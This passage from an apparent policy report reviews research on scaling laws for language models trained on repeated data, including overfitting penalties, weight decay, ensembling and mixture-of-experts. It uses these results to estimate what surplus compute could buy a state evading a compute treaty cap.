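The law is less accurate for very small datasets. The measured losses here are from the journal version of the paper, which has the same title (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025). With 100 million unique tokens, the model of the recommended size reached a loss of 8.10 after one epoch, compared with the law's prediction of about 6.1. The best model, with far more parameters and epochs, reached 3.72, which is below the law's minimum of 3.88 for a dataset of that size with any amount of compute. With 1.5 billion tokens, the error went the other way, and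 the best measured loss was 2.86, above the law's minimum of about 2.64.

Part of the problem with the smallest datasets is probably that one epoch gave the models too few parameter updates. At the batch size the team used, one pass over 100 million tokens allows only about 190. Repeating the data on these datasets more than halved the loss in the best run, which used about 7,000 times the compute of the one-epoch run. These gains are therefore a poor guide to what a state with trillions of tokens would gain from repetition.

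### Allocation and return

Muennighoff and colleagues distinguish between allocation, the division of a compute budget between a larger model and more training, and return, the improvement the compute yields. An analyst estimating the value of covert compute wants the return, but this depends on the allocation, and a competent state will look for a good allocation.

They recommend increasing both model size and epochs, with epochs growing slightly faster, because the two decay constants imply that added parameters lose value sooner than repeated tokens. Doubling the parameters takes as much compute as doubling the tokens processed. At first neither has lost much value, so the two should grow together, as under the Chinchilla law. By the time the model and the number of epochs have both grown to 6.3 times their starting point, one more parameter is worth 37% of its original value and one more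 repeated token is worth 71%, so more of the budget should go to further epochs.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* tested the law with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Increasing parameters and training tokens equally gives a model of 8.67 billion parameters trained for 7.1 epochs, which reached a loss of 2.376. The law gives 6.34 billion parameters and 9.7 epochs, and that model reached a loss of 2.359 and scored higher on the language tasks, 25.9 against 23.5. The paper also applied the law to Galactica, a scientific language model with 120 billion parameters trained for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion tokens. For the same compute, the law gives 40 billion parameters and 12.75 epochs.

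Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, reach the opposite conclusion and trace the disagreement to the borrowed base law. That law explains only 71% of the variation in loss among the 29 runs in which Muennighoff and colleagues did not repeat any data, although a Chinchilla law should describe such runs well. Refitted to those runs, it explains 99%. When Lovelace and colleagues then re-estimated the decay of excess parameters, R_N* rose from 5.31 to 3,294, which means that excess parameters hardly lose value. On this reading, the rapid decay of parameters in the original fit mostly compensated for errors in the base law.

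The objection is serious because it uses the original team's own data, and because larger models with fewer epochs performed better when Lovelace and colleagues trained the configurations that each law recommended. Their models were smaller than the pair that Muennighoff and colleagues compared, though, and in that pair the smaller model's loss was lower by less than 1%. It is therefore unsettled whether extra compute should go to larger models or more epochs. An analyst can calculate the return under both options and keep the lower loss, since a cheating state could run the same comparison on small models.

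The two ceilings together limit how far training on a fixed dataset can lower the loss. Suppose a developer trains the best model for the dataset in a single pass. Under the published constants, unlimited compute spent on the same data would lower the loss only to the level that about 95 times the first run's compute would reach with fresh data.

### How firmly the data fix the constants

The paper reports several versions of the formula, all fitted to the same 182 runs. Assuming that repeated tokens and excess parameters never lose value, the formula explains 14% of the variation in loss, and the versions in the table explain much more. The last column gives the fresh-data equivalent of unlimited compute, as a multiple of the single-pass run.

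| Version | Variation explained | Worth of 4 epochs | Worth of 16 epochs | Ceiling on data | Ceiling on model size | Ceiling on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only repeated data lose value | 74% | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | none | about 780 |
| Both lose value (published law) | 78% | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 | 6.3 | about 95 |
| Both lose value, exact geometric sum | 81% | 3.9 | 14.8 | 96 | 2.7 | about 91 |

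The exact sum fits slightly better than the published law, but its ceiling on data is six times higher. Its ceiling on model size is correspondingly lower, so the two ceilings on compute are nearly equal. The 182 runs evidently provide good information about the combined effect of more epochs and larger models, but much less about how much each contributes. The estimated value of four epochs is fairly secure, but the figure of 16 for unlimited repetition is much less so and makes little sense without the matching formula for model size.

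The ceiling on compute depends on the base law. If R* stayed at 15.4 and R_N* rose to the 3,294 that Lovelace and colleagues found, the ceiling would increase from about 95 to about 6,000. No state could get near 6,000 in practice, because that would take models thousands of times larger than the best size for a single pass over the data, and models that large relative to their data overfit badly.

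Other choices also affect the constants. Muennighoff and colleagues kept most training settings fixed and expect that a higher learning rate, for instance, would make returns diminish sooner. They always repeated the whole dataset, whereas developers commonly repeat the best documents and use the rest once. Removing more duplicates from C4 made little difference. The best number of epochs for a model of 146 million parameters with 100 million unique tokens was still 59.

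### Why the law cannot show loss rising

In the formula, more repeats always add some effective data and more parameters always add some effective size, so the predicted loss can flatten but never rise. But with 100 million tokens and a single epoch, the measured loss was higher for models above 2 billion parameters than for models of 200 million to 1 billion. In the fixed-compute runs with 44 epochs, the loss turned upward partway through training, and Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that the law predicts far too low a final loss for these runs.

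The published law was fitted to 182 runs, which exclude most of those in which repetition did harm. The team also tried a formula that allows for such harm and fitted it to 296 runs, which suggests that the published fit omits more than a hundred. Some harmful cases probably remain among the 182, because for certain datasets the team trained only one model and couldn't tell whether its loss had already passed the minimum. The team dropped the alternative formula because it made the value of repeated data fade much too slowly.

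They argued that a law for planning need not describe the damage, because a developer who sees the loss rising can stop training or choose a smaller model. They also suspected that stronger regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from memorising its training text) would turn the rise into a plateau, but they did not test this.

The defence holds for a state that has the resources for trial runs and knows what to look for. For one that simply trains on the same text many times, the law gives an upper limit on the benefit. In later experiments, about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than the single pass. This is impossible under the law, because D′ is never smaller than U.

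## Finding where further repetition stops helping

An extra pass over the same text can raise a model's loss on held-out text because the model begins to memorise. Early in training, the model mostly learns patterns, such as grammar and common facts, that also help it predict other text. Later, it can reduce its error on the training text only by storing details peculiar to those documents, and these details distort its predictions on other text. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) reports this pattern in small models trained on 10 million to 100 million tokens of web text. Training loss kept falling, but the loss on held-out text reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose. Larger models reached the minimum sooner.

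Their theory uses a simplified model of training and splits the error into a part shared by all models trained on the same data and a part that differs between models. When a model has as many parameters as training examples, only the second part keeps growing late in training. The point where further repetition stops helping limits how much compute a cheating state can usefully put into repeating its data.

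### The first evidence of harm

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were unique and 10% came from a small subset repeated many times. When that subset was 0.1% of the data and was repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed only about as well as one with 400 million.

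The damage was worst at an intermediate number of repeats. A few repeats did little harm, and so did very many repeats of a tiny subset. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in the middle range the model can memorise the subset, but only by using much of its capacity. The damage peaked when the training loss on the repeated text approached zero. As Chai and Xiong describe it, *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) extended the experiment to as many as 20,000 repeats and again studied which count does the most damage.

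Loss can also understate the harm from repetition. With 3% repeated data at the worst repeat count, overall loss rose by no more than it would if the model were 15% smaller. But on a test of copying a passage from the prompt, the model did no better than one a third of its size. An estimate of effective compute based on loss would miss most of that damage.

In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) examined what makes a model vulnerable to repeated data, using T5 models, which learn by filling gaps in a passage. The largest of three models, trained on 134 million unique tokens, did worse than the middle one trained on four times as many, despite using more compute. The number of epochs alone did not explain the damage. After 256 epochs, a model trained on 134 million tokens had overfitted badly, while the same model trained on 537 million had not.

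The researchers then tested the effects of model size and compute separately. Some of their models used each layer several times, which raised the number of operations without adding parameters. This caused no clear increase in overfitting, but adding parameters at similar compute made overfitting worse. Replacing web text with Wikipedia did not help.

### A law with a penalty for repetition

These findings suggest a cost that rises with the number of repeats and the size of the model and falls with the amount of unique text. Lovelace and colleagues add exactly such a term to the Chinchilla law:

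L = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R)]^β + P · R · N/U

R is again the number of repeats, or epochs minus one. The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and the last term is the penalty for overfitting. Each repeat shrinks the third term but increases the penalty, so the loss can rise once the penalty grows faster than the third term shrinks. With one epoch, R is zero and the formula is the ordinary Chinchilla law.

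The team trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla constants to the single-epoch runs, then estimated P at 0.023. With this one extra constant, the formula explained 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data law refitted to the same runs.

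Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to the number of epochs to zero gives the point at which a model of fixed size should stop:

best epochs = [βB · U^(1−β) / (P · N)]^(1/(1+β))

With the fitted constants (B = 4,964 and β = 0.427), training a model of 250 million parameters on 200 million unique tokens should stop after about 8 epochs. Doubling the model's size without adding text cuts the best number of epochs by almost 40%.

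A more flexible version replaces the penalty with P · R^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ and explains 99% of the variation. Its exponent δ is about 1.7, so each epoch does more damage than the one before.

The table gives the results Lovelace and colleagues got when they trained the models chosen using each law. For their own law, they used the flexible version. The last figure in each cell is the perplexity, the exponential of the loss.

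| Unique tokens | FLOP | Chinchilla law | Effective-data law | Penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 280 million parameters, 12 epochs: 25.3 | 500 million, 7 epochs: 23.9 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 22.9 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 390 million, 8 epochs: 19.0 | 550 million, 6 epochs: 18.7 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 18.5 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 700 million, 10 epochs: 20.4 | 950 million, 7 epochs: 19.3 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs: 17.7 |

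The penalty law gave the best result each time, and its lead was largest with the most compute. The last two rows show that, with 500 million tokens, doubling the compute raised perplexity under both older laws because much of the extra compute went to harmful repeats. A state that divided its surplus compute badly could end up with a worse model than if it had used only half that compute.

The form of the penalty carries over to other data better than its size does. On a corpus filtered for educational content, P was within about 5% of its original value. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the formula to the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, it again fit better than the effective-data law, but P was 0.003, about an eighth of its original value. So an analyst can't apply the P from one training setup to another.

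### Measuring a repeat against fresh text

Chai and Xiong measured how much repetition raises loss instead of inferring it from a fitted law. They compared each repeated run with a one-epoch run that used a model of the same size and the same total number of tokens, all of them fresh. The two runs used equal compute, so the difference in loss shows the effect of repetition. Their main grid covered models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, and up to 16 epochs.

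Across 113 runs with a measurable difference, one variable accounted for nearly all of the cost:

z = (epochs − 1) · N/U

excess loss ≈ 0.0203 · z^1.07

This combination of quantities also appears in the penalty used by Lovelace and colleagues. N includes the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents the vocabulary. The excess loss is measured in bits per byte of text, so token size does not affect it. At four bytes per token, 0.01 bits per byte is a difference of about 0.028 in the loss per token used elsewhere.

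The benefit of repetition needs a different baseline, a model trained once on the same unique text. On that baseline, the critical epoch count, where repeats are worth half as much as fresh text on average, follows

critical epoch count ≈ 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

where D counts all the tokens processed, including repeats. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 5.5 epochs, and at 300 it gives 10.6. Model size hardly matters once D/N is fixed. The count rises with D/N because the cost of a repeat falls faster than the gain from fresh text does. The effective-data law put the figure at about 25 whatever the ratio.

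A data-poor state has a fixed stock of text and must choose a model size and a number of epochs. Chai and Xiong combined their cost formula with a fit to the single-epoch runs and searched for the best way to divide each compute budget between the two. The best model size and number of epochs both grow roughly as the square root of compute until the loss stops improving. Predicted loss is lowest at 5.3 epochs and 164 million parameters for 500 million unique tokens, and at 5.6 epochs and 297 million parameters for 1 billion. For 1.5 billion tokens it is lowest at 6.1 epochs, but the best model there is the largest in the grid, so the true minimum may lie beyond it.

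With 500 million unique tokens, the best run uses 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. That is about 35 times C*, the compute used by the largest run that needs no repetition at 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio is nearly the same for 1 billion tokens. If the ratio also held for 33 trillion tokens, a run that repeated data could use about 10^28 FLOP before the loss began to rise.

The exact location of the minimum is less certain than these figures suggest because it comes from a fitted surface. Among the actual runs near 500 million and 1.5 billion unique tokens, the lowest loss came from the largest model after four epochs. The surface is very flat on the way to the minimum. A developer who did not account for repetition and chose models up to a fifth too small would raise the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte. Small mistakes in dividing the compute therefore matter little until the state passes the turning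 point.

### Why studies disagreed about large models

Some researchers had found that repetition harms large models more than small ones, and others had not. Chai and Xiong tested three designs and attribute much of the disagreement to what each experiment held fixed as the models grew.

| Held fixed | Change in z as the model grows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens, U (1 billion) | Rises in proportion to size | Best number of epochs falls from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion |
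| Unique tokens per parameter, U/N (2.5) | Falls slightly | Best number of epochs stays between 3.7 and 4.4 on web text |
| Training tokens per parameter, D/N (20), half from a subset seen eight times | Falls slightly | Cost of repetition on web text falls by a third between 45 million and 1.2 billion parameters |

The value of z falls slightly because embeddings make up a smaller share of larger models. Xue and colleagues held U fixed, so their larger models had less text per parameter and overfitted sooner. In their best-known comparison, Muennighoff and colleagues trained for four epochs at about 20 training tokens per parameter. That gives a z of about 0.6 and a predicted increase in loss of only 0.01 bits per byte. Hernandez and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with a repeated subset of 100 million tokens. For that subset alone, z is nearly 800, so severe damage is unsurprising.

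The first row applies to a state that cannot find more text. If it uses its surplus compute to build a larger model, repeating the data will stop helping after fewer epochs. A permitted developer that gathers more text as its models grow would not see the same decline.

The runs with 1 billion unique tokens also provide an independent check on Lovelace and colleagues, who used a different optimiser and corpus. The predictions in the table use the flexible version of their law and count embeddings in the model size.

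| Parameters | Best epochs, measured | Best epochs, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 | 14 |
| 252 million | 7.9 | 10 |
| 511 million | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The agreement is close, given that the constants come from other models and other text. The number of epochs at which repetition becomes harmful is fairly well established for models of this size.

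One remaining disagreement is over how much repetition can help. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the effective-data approach but let the value of repeated text vary with the model and the dataset. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that repeats lose value as models grow and as unique tokens per parameter increase. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, their formula implies that unlimited repetition adds at most as much as about four extra datasets of fresh text for a 600-million-parameter model and two for a 3-billion-parameter model. Muennighoff and colleagues had put the limit at about 15 for every model.

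Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend, that repeats gain value as the number of tokens per parameter rises. They point out that Qin and colleagues inferred the value of repeats from a fitted law, which turns small errors in loss into large errors in effective data. The training settings also differed, since Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, a form of regularisation, and Chai and Xiong used none. Until someone tests both methods under the same settings, an analyst should be wary of assuming that a small model trained on a lot of text can repeat it more often.

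### What to do beyond the turning point

The two laws have different implications for compute left over once the state reaches the best epoch count. Under the law of Lovelace and colleagues, the state should use it to train a larger model for fewer epochs. Under Chai and Xiong's fitted surface, any further compute raises the loss, however the state divides it between model size and epochs. But their surface covers only runs with at least five training tokens per parameter, and they accept that much larger models trained for fewer epochs might do better.

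Lovelace and colleagues trained several models in this range. The table lists those with standard regularisation, each with the size and number of epochs that their law gives for the budget.

| Unique tokens | FLOP | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10^18 | 350 million | 6 | 23.4 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 700 million | 5 | 22.9 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10^19 | 3 billion | 2 | 23.1 |
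| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 700 million | 5 | 18.5 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10^19 | 5 billion | 2 | 18.2 |

Moving to larger models and fewer epochs also helped only up to a point. With 500 million tokens, the best of these runs used about 270 times C*, which is about eight times the compute at which Chai and Xiong predict that gains end for the same amount of text. The two groups therefore agree that the gains end but disagree about how much compute a state can use before they do. Differences in training settings probably explain part of the gap, since stronger regularisation delays the harm from repetition.

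As a first estimate, an analyst could assume that extra compute has no value beyond about 35 times C* in a case unfavourable to the cheater, and beyond about 270 times C* in a favourable one. Both multiples come from very small datasets. They might be lower for larger datasets, because the penalty for a given number of epochs depends on the ratio of N to U, while the gain from more text shrinks as the dataset grows.

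The formulas are unreliable at large scale. In the four-epoch comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, repetition raised the loss of the 8.7-billion-parameter model by about 0.011. The simple penalty of Lovelace and colleagues gives 0.014, which is close, but the formula of Chai and Xiong gives about 0.032. The flexible version of the Lovelace penalty gives 0.038, so it is riskier to extrapolate than the simple version, even though it fits small models better. For a dense model with 1.65 trillion parameters and 33 trillion unique tokens, the flexible version would make the penalty for a second pass more than ten times its benefit, while the simple version would leave a small net gain.

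### Text that tolerates fewer passes

The turning point also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained the same small model separately on seven sources and found that repetition began to raise the loss sooner on more predictable text. After 16 epochs, the loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen at all. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs for code fell from 3.1 to 2.5 as models grew, and 12 epochs were worse than one at every size. This is a problem for a state that wants a strong programming model, because code is among the first kinds of text to run short.

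Repeating only part of the data does less harm than the formula for z suggests. When Chai and Xiong drew some of the training tokens from a repeated subset and the rest from fresh text, the formula overstated the harm about fourfold, though every mixture still did worse than fresh text alone. The spacing of repeats also matters. Showing the model each block several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with returning to it once per epoch.

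### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of these results come from dense models. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit sooner than dense ones. They trained dense and sparse models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters, the largest with 8.5 billion in total. They fixed training at 20 tokens per active parameter and reduced the amount of unique text, so each model saw it more often.

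At 80 million active parameters, a dense model could be trained for eight passes over its data with little harm, while repetition began to harm sparse models at four passes. The sparse models remained ahead of the dense ones up to 16 passes, because they started with a large advantage, but had fallen well behind by 32. The pattern was similar for web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles.

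Total parameters, rather than active ones, determined how quickly a model overfitted. A dense model with 200 million parameters overfitted at a rate between those of two sparse models with 158 million and 244 million total parameters, although each sparse model used only 80 million per token. Xue and colleagues found the same in 2023, when a sparse model overfitted almost exactly like a dense model of similar total size that needed over twice as much computation.

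Jha and colleagues suspected that the router, which assigns tokens to experts, was the cause. Its choices settled early in training, so each expert kept seeing the same small share of the text. But dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, greatly reduced overfitting without making the router's choices less fixed. The main problem therefore seems to be what the experts learn from their share of the text.

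Repetition could still hurt a sparse model with a very large dataset. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has about 22 times as many total parameters as active ones. If a state made it 20 times larger and trained it for five epochs on the original 32 trillion tokens, the training would use 100 times the compute. With total parameters in the formula, z would be about 0.7, and the repetition would add about 0.04 to the loss per token. Five times as much fresh text would lower the loss by only about 0.01, using the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. Even if the formula overstated the added loss threefold, as it did for the 8.7-billion-parameter model, the four extra passes would bring no gain. For a dense model with the same compute per token, the added loss would be only about 0.001, so a state planning to repeat its data heavily would have good reason to give up some of the efficiency of a sparse design.

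## Getting more from fixed data with other training methods

Most experiments in which repetition did harm used ordinary training settings, which developers chose for models that see each text once. A state with surplus compute could change these settings. The Stanford study *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, examined how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute.

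With the usual settings, more compute soon stopped helping. The best model had 600 million parameters and reached a loss of 3.75 after four epochs. A model more than twice as large did slightly worse. The best run used about 240 times C*, the compute of the largest run that needs no repeated data, which is close to the upper estimate of 270 from the earlier experiments. Kim and colleagues then discouraged memorisation more strongly and averaged several models.

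### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every parameter a little at each update:

new value = (1 − ηλ) × old value − learning step

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. A parameter stays large only if the training text keeps reinforcing it. Patterns that occur in many documents do this throughout each epoch, while a detail found in only one document does it once per epoch.

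Developers usually set λ to 0.1. With the learning rate Kim and colleagues used for their largest model, a parameter that training did not reinforce would keep about 93% of its value over one epoch at λ = 0.1, but only about 9% at λ = 3.2, so at the higher value the effect of a document's peculiarities mostly fades before the model trains on that document again.

Kim and colleagues searched for the best learning rate, number of epochs and weight decay separately at each model size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for 600 million and 1.4 billion. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew:

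L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

N is in billions of parameters. The separate searches were necessary because the loss no longer fell steadily when the team reused the small model's weight decay for the larger ones.

Lovelace and colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 1.0, kept the other settings fixed, and found that the coefficient P in their overfitting penalty fell by about 70%. If the other constants in their simple law stayed the same, the best number of epochs would rise about 2.3-fold, from 8 to about 19 for a 250-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues saw a similar change in a 300-million-parameter model, whose best number of epochs rose from 8 to 16.

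Strong weight decay makes the model learn more slowly at first. The law of Lovelace and colleagues gives a compute budget below which the usual setting is still better.

### Averaging several models

To build an ensemble, a developer trains several models separately on the same text and averages their predictions. The models differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training text, but they make somewhat different errors, which averaging partly cancels. Adding models to the ensemble does not speed up overfitting the way adding parameters to a single model does.

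Kim and colleagues averaged models of 300 million parameters, each trained with the best settings for a single model. Averaging three of them gave a loss below 3.43, the fitted curve's value for one infinitely large model. By a similar curve, the loss would approach 3.34 as the number of models grew without limit.

The best settings for a large ensemble differed from the best settings for one model. Doubling the epochs and halving the weight decay raised each member's own loss from about 3.57 to 3.71, but lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27. Members that overfit more seem to learn more varied things from the same text. Using larger members in the ensemble lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

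Neither a sparse model nor simple merging gives the same benefit as averaging the predictions of independently trained models. Ten small models trained jointly, like the experts in a sparse model, beat a single small model by only 0.02. Averaging the parameters of independently trained models gave results close to random guessing.

### How far to trust the fitted limits

The figures 3.43, 3.34, 3.27 and 3.17 are asymptotes, the levels at which fitted curves flatten out. No actual model reached them in the way the curves describe. The curve for single models has three adjustable constants and was fitted to measurements at only four model sizes. Repeating the runs with other random seeds moved its asymptote by up to 0.02.

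The figure of 3.17 relies on two extrapolations. The team fitted a curve to ensembles of up to five members at each of four model sizes and took each curve's asymptote. They then fitted another curve through those four asymptotes and extended it to infinite model size.

Kim and colleagues estimated that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to reach the same loss as the combined recipe. That estimate relies on a third fitted curve. The figures are lower for the models they actually trained, at 3.75 times for an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models and 2.09 times for a single model of that size. These are better central values for an analyst to use, with 5.17 as an upper estimate.

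It is even less certain whether the gain persists with much more text. The team repeated the experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and found at least a fivefold gain each time. DeepSeek's training set is about 20,000 times larger than the largest of these. The argument for a constant gain is that the curves for the different recipes fall at nearly the same rate towards nearly the same floor, between 1.89 and 1.96.

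That floor depends heavily on the formula. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested well-regularised models on 100 million to 400 million tokens and fitted a law in which a shortage of text harms a large model more than a small one. That law matched their runs and those of Kim and colleagues better than the Chinchilla form did, but its floor was only 0.31. Two reasonable laws fitted to similar small experiments can therefore give completely different limits for unlimited text.

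### Compressing an ensemble into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one member, which matters to a state that wants to run many copies. Distillation reduces the compute needed. The developer has the ensemble generate a large amount of text, then trains a single student model on that text mixed with the original data.

Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models into a single student model of the same size as each member. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, and the student reached 3.36 with an eighth of the total parameters. The best single model of that size trained directly on the data had reached 3.57, so the student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

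Even with a single teacher, a student of the same size reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with the teacher's 3.71. The original text was essential, as a student trained only on generated text ended at 4.07. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that a student the same size as its teacher in effect combines the teacher with a second, newly initialized model, which would make this another form of ensembling.

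### The price in compute

Three models of 300 million parameters, each trained for 16 epochs on 200 million tokens, use

3 × 6 × (300 million) × (16 × 200 million) ≈ 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP

Training a model of 10 million parameters for one epoch on the same text, at 20 tokens per parameter, would take 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, so the ensemble takes about 1,400 times as much compute. The table gives the same calculation for the other methods. The rows for students include the compute for training the teacher and for generating 10 billion tokens of text at two operations per parameter per token.

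| Method, with 200 million unique tokens | Loss | FLOP | Multiple of C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 600-million model, 4 epochs, usual weight decay | 3.75 | 2.9 × 10^18 | 240 |
| One 300-million model, 16 epochs, strong weight decay | 3.57 | 5.8 × 10^18 | 480 |
| One 1.4-billion model, 8 epochs, strong weight decay | about 3.47 | 1.3 × 10^19 | 1,100 |
| Three 300-million models, 16 epochs each | below 3.43 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 1,400 |
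| Student of a single 300-million teacher | about 3.43 | 4.2 × 10^19 | 3,500 |
| Eight 300-million models, 32 epochs each | 3.32 | 9.2 × 10^19 | 7,700 |
| Student of the eight-model ensemble | 3.36 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 13,000 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that two models of 300 million parameters are better than one of 600 million. The total number of parameters was the same, but the pair took twice as much training compute because the smaller models needed 16 epochs each and the larger one only 8.

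Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, asked when an ensemble is the best use of a given budget. They trained models on 25 million to 400 million tokens and fitted a law for the loss as a function of text, model size, epochs and number of members. According to their rule of thumb, a second member is worthwhile only above

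C ≈ 14,000 × U^1.9

For 200 million tokens, that is about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, or 7,000 times C*. Adding a third member is worthwhile only above about 24,000 times C*.

These thresholds are much higher than the 1,400 times C* at which Kim and colleagues got such good results with three models. Part of the difference is probably that Baron and colleagues already averaged several snapshots, copies of the model saved at different times, from each training run. This captures some of the benefit of an ensemble without extra training, so a second run adds less. *q0* (2026) had similarly used the snapshots of a single run to build ensembles that needed less compute.

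The later study also confirms the gains. With 100 million tokens, the older recipe with fixed weight decay reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 FLOP. Baron and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to the size of each run and added ensembling. They reached a loss of 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. Without ensembling, the adjusted settings delayed the rise in loss but did not prevent it. The largest of these runs used about 33,000 times C*.

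### What a threefold or tenfold surplus buys

The best use of a state's surplus compute depends on how large its permitted run is relative to its supply of text. If the permitted run uses all the text once, it equals C*. Ten times that compute would then be enough to train a model about 3.2 times larger for 3.2 epochs. Ensembling would be a poor use of the surplus, since the threshold at which it becomes worthwhile is hundreds of times higher still. That threshold falls slowly as the dataset grows, but for 33 trillion tokens it would still be about 2,000 times C*.

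Weight decay is different because it takes no extra compute. By Baron and colleagues' fitted formula, a state that split a tenfold compute surplus equally between model size and epochs should raise its weight decay about 3.4-fold. The table estimates the benefit using the simple penalty from Lovelace and colleagues. It assumes 33 trillion unique tokens, the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, and a 70% cut in the penalty with no other effect on learning.

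| Surplus over C* | Overfitting penalty, usual weight decay | Penalty, strong weight decay | Effective compute, usual | Effective compute, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.0015 | 0.0004 | 2.5x | 2.8x |
| 10x | 0.0079 | 0.0024 | 3.1x | 6.8x |

Strong weight decay hardly matters for a threefold surplus, but for a tenfold surplus it more than doubles the value of a run that repeats its text. But if extra parameters kept their full value, putting the whole surplus into a larger model, as in the harsh example at the start, would be worth 7.1 times the permitted run. Strong weight decay therefore matters most if they lose some of that value. The penalty is based on far smaller models, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

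Covert compute loses some of its value if the cap is so high that permitted developers have already repeated their text until it stopped helping. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the regularised 1.4-billion-parameter model used 4.7 times as much compute as the best ordinary run and did as well as the ordinary recipe would with 2.09 times as much text. Doubling the text would justify at most about 4.4 times the compute, since C* grows with the square of the text supply. A threefold or tenfold surplus of compute would therefore keep a good part of its value even under such a cap. But permitted developers could also use strong weight decay, which would leave the cheater only the benefit of the larger model.

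Ensembles become practical for a state with little text and a lot of hidden hardware. With 1.8 trillion tokens, C* is about 10^24 FLOP, and the same three-model method would take 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could do that in about 12 weeks, while one with 10,000 would need 11 years. With 33 trillion tokens, even the larger project would need about 75 years.

Small specialised datasets are an exception, because extra passes over them take little compute. Kim and colleagues further trained Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

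| Further training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and several epochs | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. That figure is generous because the run on 73 billion tokens did not use the smaller batches that helped so much on 4 billion. The result still matters for mathematics and code, where good text is scarcest. Because the eight models shared a starting point, averaging their parameters into a single model worked slightly better than the ensemble.

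Each pass over the 4 billion tokens takes less than 10^21 FLOP for all eight models, under a thousandth of a 10^24 FLOP cap. Developers who obey the treaty could easily run such passes within the cap. The method makes specialised text less scarce for everyone, so it adds little to the value of cheating.

### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model predicts the same next tokens on every pass through a text. When a masked diffusion language model is trained, a random share of the tokens in a passage, from none to all of them, is hidden on each pass, and the model fills the gaps using the text on both sides. A passage of L tokens can be masked in 2^L ways, so the model rarely sees exactly the same problem twice. To generate text, it starts with a fully masked passage and fills it in over several steps.

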